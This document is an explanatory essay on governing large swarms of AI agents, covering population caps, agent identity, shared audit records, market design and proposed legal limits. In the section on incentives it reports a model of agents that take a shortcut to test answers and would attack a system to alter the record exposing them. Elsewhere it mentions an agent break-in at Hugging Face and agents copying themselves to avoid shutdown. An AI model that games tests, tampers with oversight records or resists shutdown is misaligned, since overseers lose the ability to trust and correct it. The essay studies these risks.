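Suppose 100 companies each run 100 agents on a public records website that works well with up to 8,000. Each agent earns its owner $10 a day, but each agent above 8,000 slows everyone's work, which costs the companies a total of $50 a day, or 50 cents each. A company that withdraws 20 agents on its own gives up $200 a day and gets back only $10, so it has no financial reason to do so, although the other 99 companies gain $990 between them. If all 100 companies withdraw 20 agents, each gives up $200 a day and gains $1,000.

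If n companies run equal numbers of agents, a company that withdraws one agent saves $50/n and gives up $10, so it gains only if n is below 5. Four companies running 2,500 agents each would therefore withdraw some out of self-interest, but a hundred companies running the same 10,000 agents would not.

Restraint can also put a company at a disadvantage. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while the other ten bring home a catch, so fewer captains are likely to turn back next time. Reid and colleagues expect the same of agents that share a resource, and conclude that voluntary restraint won't protect it. But they cite classical research showing that people can sustain a shared resource if they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeat offences.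 For agents, that requires someone to see the total and someone to enforce a limit on it.

### Three tiers of governance

Whether anyone can limit the total depends on which rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept shared rules that they negotiate or a platform sets. The third is an open environment, such as the public web, where no authority covers everyone and any common standards are voluntary.

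| Safeguard | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the number of agents | The organisation sets a cap | The platform divides a total among members | Each operator can cap only its own agents |
| Emergency pause | The organisation stops every agent | The platform pauses the shared service | Nobody can stop them all |
| Tracing harm | The organisation checks its own logs | Members join their logs through shared identities | Works only for agents with a voluntary identity |
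| Testing the group | The organisation tests the whole system | The rules require joint tests | Operators test against imagined opponents |
| Human approval | Covers every agent | Each member covers its own agents | Each operator covers its own agents |

A company can easily misjudge its tier, because its customer-service agent leaves the first tier as soon as a customer sends their own agent. Even two departments of one business can need shared rules if they have different goals and neither can give the other orders.

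### A population cap at each tier

Within one organisation, capping the number of agents is mostly an engineering task. The program that launches agents can count those running, including sub-agents, and stop launching more at a set limit, such as 500. The main weakness is that employees can start uncounted agents in other ways, such as through office software. The organisation can reduce this risk by giving credentials only to counted agents, so that others can't open its files or send its email.

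Under shared rules, someone has to divide the total. The records website could give each of the 100 companies 80 places, but a company that needs only 10 would leave 70 idle while another waits. Dividing places by past use would reduce this waste, but it would favour established companies and reward them for running too many agents before the cap began.

A website can't count the agents sharing an account, so it may have to cap requests instead of agents. This protects its servers, but it wouldn't prevent harm that comes from the number of agents, such as when a group is large enough to find a new way to attack the site. A cap on one platform can also move surplus agents to another.

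Platforms may need tighter limits in an emergency. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact trigger from members so that agents can't stay just below it. But honest operators can't plan for a limit they don't know.

In an open environment, a website can still limit its own visitors, but it may not know who they are. If it admits only the first 8,000 accounts, one operator could register all 8,000 and shut everyone else out. Computer scientists call this use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. A cap can therefore leave honest users worse off if accounts are free to create.

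### Identity, records and a signal to slow down

To share out a total fairly, a service has to know which agents have the same owner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding, which means confirming who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID, linked to the agent that started it, so that 50 sub-agents would count against one owner's allowance.

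Web agents that identify themselves have long done so by sending a name that anyone can copy, and impostors already do. Web Bot Auth, a newer scheme, makes this impersonation harder. The operator creates a pair of digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. A valid signature shows which operator sent the request, but not how many agents that operator runs or which customer each one serves.

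Payment companies have moved faster, perhaps because banks and shops need to know who is liable for a purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. But little agent activity takes place on checkout pages, so payment systems would miss most of what agents do.

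Reid and colleagues also draw on *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by South and colleagues. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. Large platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have little reason to issue them to anyone else's. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for secure websites by issuing free certificates automatically, but nobody has set up an equivalent for agents.

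Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know every website that accepts it. One solution is to make credentials expire quickly. If they last a day, an agent that loses its permission can carry on for up to a day. Cutting their lifetime to a minute shortens that delay, but a million agents would then need almost 17,000 renewals a second, and a fault at the issuer would soon lock them all out.

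Shared records have to connect what different companies' agents did. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company digitally sign its part of a common log, which would reveal any later changes. The signature also stops the company from denying that it made an entry, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

Agents also need a signal to slow down, so a shared service could publish its load to every operator. If 10,000 agents all left at 95% load and came back at 50%, the service would swing between crowded and empty, so operators would have to cut back gradually or at random times. Slowing down would still be voluntary, so the service would need identities and records to find operators that never slow down.

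### What finance built after 2010

US regulators took nearly five months to publish their main report on the flash crash of May 2010, partly because they had to combine records from many firms and exchanges. In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, to build a single record called the consolidated audit trail. It tracks every order for US shares and listed options from when a customer places it, through any changes, until it is cancelled or executed. It also links a customer's orders across brokers. A service would need the same kind of link to recognise one operator behind many agents.

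The SEC approved a detailed plan in November 2016, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, eight years after the original order. By 2024, the system cost roughly $200 million a year to run, several times what the SEC had expected in 2016. The industry also fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, which had let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers.

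Privacy critics objected to putting millions of investors' details in one place because they feared hackers would steal the data and didn't want the government tracking people it didn't suspect of anything. The SEC dropped the requirement to report Social Security numbers in 2020, and dropped the requirement for names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades by a code and ask the broker who the customer is.

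This record can't replace a limit. Brokers have until 8 am on the next trading day to report, so it can explain a crash only after it has happened. It also leaves out futures, which a different regulator oversees, even though the 2010 crash began in a futures contract. A shared record of agents' actions could have similar gaps if it covered websites but not email, or one country but not its neighbours.

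Agents would be harder to record than trades. A trade has a price, a quantity and a time, while an agent might edit a contract or persuade another agent to do something. Regulators can require reports from brokers because brokers need permission to operate, but anyone with a computer can start an agent. Regulators also may not have eight years to act, because the number of agents can grow quickly, as the rush of registrations on Moltbook showed.

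### Markets, incentives and standards

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes deliberately designing the markets in which agents deal with each other. It calls this emerging layer of markets a sandbox economy. According to *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), the paper warns that without deliberate design, the sandbox economy will emerge by accident and spill over into the human economy. A designed market could auction the records website's 8,000 places each day. Companies would then withdraw the agents that earned them least, and a high price would show that the site needed more capacity.

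But a bank might outbid a tenant who needs a record to fight an eviction. Reid and colleagues report another of Tomašev's concerns, that capable agents could earn money, buy more computing power and become even more capable. Giving everyone the same starting budget would help, but only if nobody could collect several budgets under false names.

Another approach is to remove the reward for harmful behaviour. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, uses a branch of mathematics that describes how many interchangeable agents respond to the group's overall behaviour. The worked example is July's Hugging Face break-in. In this model, agents have found a shortcut to the answers in a test, and attacking another system could let them alter the record that would expose it. An attack is worthwhile only if they think that somebody will check how they got their answers. No agent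 attacks unless the probability they give to such a check is above

η / (η + ψ + cM)

Here η is how risky an attack seems, ψ is how far one attacker can alter the record, M is the largest size the population reaches, and c is how much each member adds to the group's power to alter the record. Suppose η and ψ are both 1 and c is 0.01. The threshold is then 33% when M is 100 and 8% when M is 1,000, so a suspicion too weak to make a small group attack could be enough to make a large one attack. If nobody can alter the record, ψ and c are both 0 and the threshold is 100%, so no agent attacks, no matter how many agents there are.

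This approach is attractive because the operator doesn't need to know what the agents want. But somebody has to control the environment, and nobody controls the public web the way a company controls its own tests. Graber also acknowledges that one example can't show that the method works in general. The model describes the hundreds of agents that responded to discoveries during the incident, but not the few that made those discoveries.

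Voluntary standards can start sooner because they don't need a central authority. Chan and colleagues suggest separate website entrances for agents, with higher rate limits than the ones people use. Operators would then benefit from identifying their agents, and a website could close the agents' entrance in an emergency while people kept using theirs. Such standards become more useful as more operators adopt them, but the operators that cause the most trouble have the least reason to join.

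A certificate of good behaviour can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites certified by the company TRUSTe for their privacy practices were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its seal. A certification scheme for agents would have to check operators' claims and withdraw certificates from those that broke the rules, which again raises the question of who would enforce the rules.

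Baronchelli thinks the most likely result is that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly and nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He prefers to divide powers among institutions, as financial markets do. One body could set the total, another could keep the records and a third could hear complaints. This would prevent one company from controlling everything, but the response to an emergency could be slow unless the bodies had agreed beforehand who may order a pause.

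### Should large swarms be illegal?

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that large swarms should be outlawed because people can keep track of only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents. A fixed limit on the number of agents is easier to understand than an auction or a mathematical model, and it doesn't rely on agents to monitor each other.

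Ten agents is hard to defend as a general limit. A reviewer might manage 15 agents that each ask two simple questions an hour, but fail to follow one that writes thousands of lines of code. A ban would also stop useful work, since nobody has shown that nine agents could have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The law would also have to define a swarm. If it counted only agents that their operator meant to work together, it would have missed the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in, which were supposed to work alone. If it counted all agents that could reach each other, it might cover every agent on the web. Limiting the size of each swarm also wouldn't limit the total number of agents, because ten million people could legally run nine each, or 90 million in all.

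A narrower rule might keep some of the benefit. A government could require any operator that runs more than, say, 1,000 connected agents to have a licence, pass an outside test and be able to shut the agents down. Operators might split their agents among several companies to avoid the rule, so regulators would still need to know who controlled each company.

### Surveillance and the advantage of size

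Tying agents to people creates a record of what those people read, buy and ask about. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and suppress new ideas. Agent IDs could also help attackers choose targets, for example by showing which agents handle a wealthy person's money.

Enforcing a limit often takes less information than investigating an owner. To enforce an allowance of 80 agents per owner, a website has to know which agents share an owner, but not who that owner is. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only under a legal order, much as internet providers do with their customers' details. But if one intermediary held everyone's names, it would be as tempting to hackers as a central database.

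*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent, but only after something has gone wrong. Investigators put a distinctive piece of text (a canary) where the agent will read it, and the agent's provider then searches its records for that text to find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to hide. For operators who were, the researchers designed canaries whose meaning survives rewording, so that filtering them out also makes the agent worse at its task. This method doesn't require every agent to register, but it can't set a limit in advance, and providers have to keep searchable records.

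Most of these schemes favor large companies, which can more easily pay for audits and bid for places. If each big supplier has its own identity system, customers may also find it hard to leave. Having better agents is another advantage. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. People with the stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker one didn't notice. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. A cap that gave everyone the same number of agents wouldn't remove this gap, and might make the quality of each agent matter more.

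A company's size can also help protect a shared resource. In the opening example, a company that ran 40% of the agents and bore 40% of the damage would save $20 a day by withdrawing one agent, twice what it would give up. If a regulator broke up the company to increase competition, it would weaken this reason for restraint and would need an enforceable limit to replace it.

### Agents outside every scheme

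Anyone can download an open-weight model and run agents on their own computer. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor such agents. They suggest collecting incident reports from the people and agents that deal with them, though a report about an anonymous agent may give investigators few leads. Reid and colleagues note that if agents learned to copy themselves to new computers and avoid shutdown, nobody would have the authority to stop them everywhere.

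A service can still limit the load from agents that it can't identify. Suppose it handles 30,000 requests a minute and reserves 24,000 for identified users. If 100,000 unidentified agents arrive, they share the other 6,000, and identified users can carry on as long as refusing the excess requests takes little work. People with good reasons to stay anonymous would be worse off, because they would have to share those 6,000 requests with the agents.

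Limiting requests doesn't help when the harm doesn't come from heavy traffic. Unidentified agents could spread a false claim or push up a price while making very few requests. Limiting how many of these agents exist would mean controlling the computers they run on. A cloud company might notice one customer running 10,000 agents, but it wouldn't see 10,000 people each running one at home.
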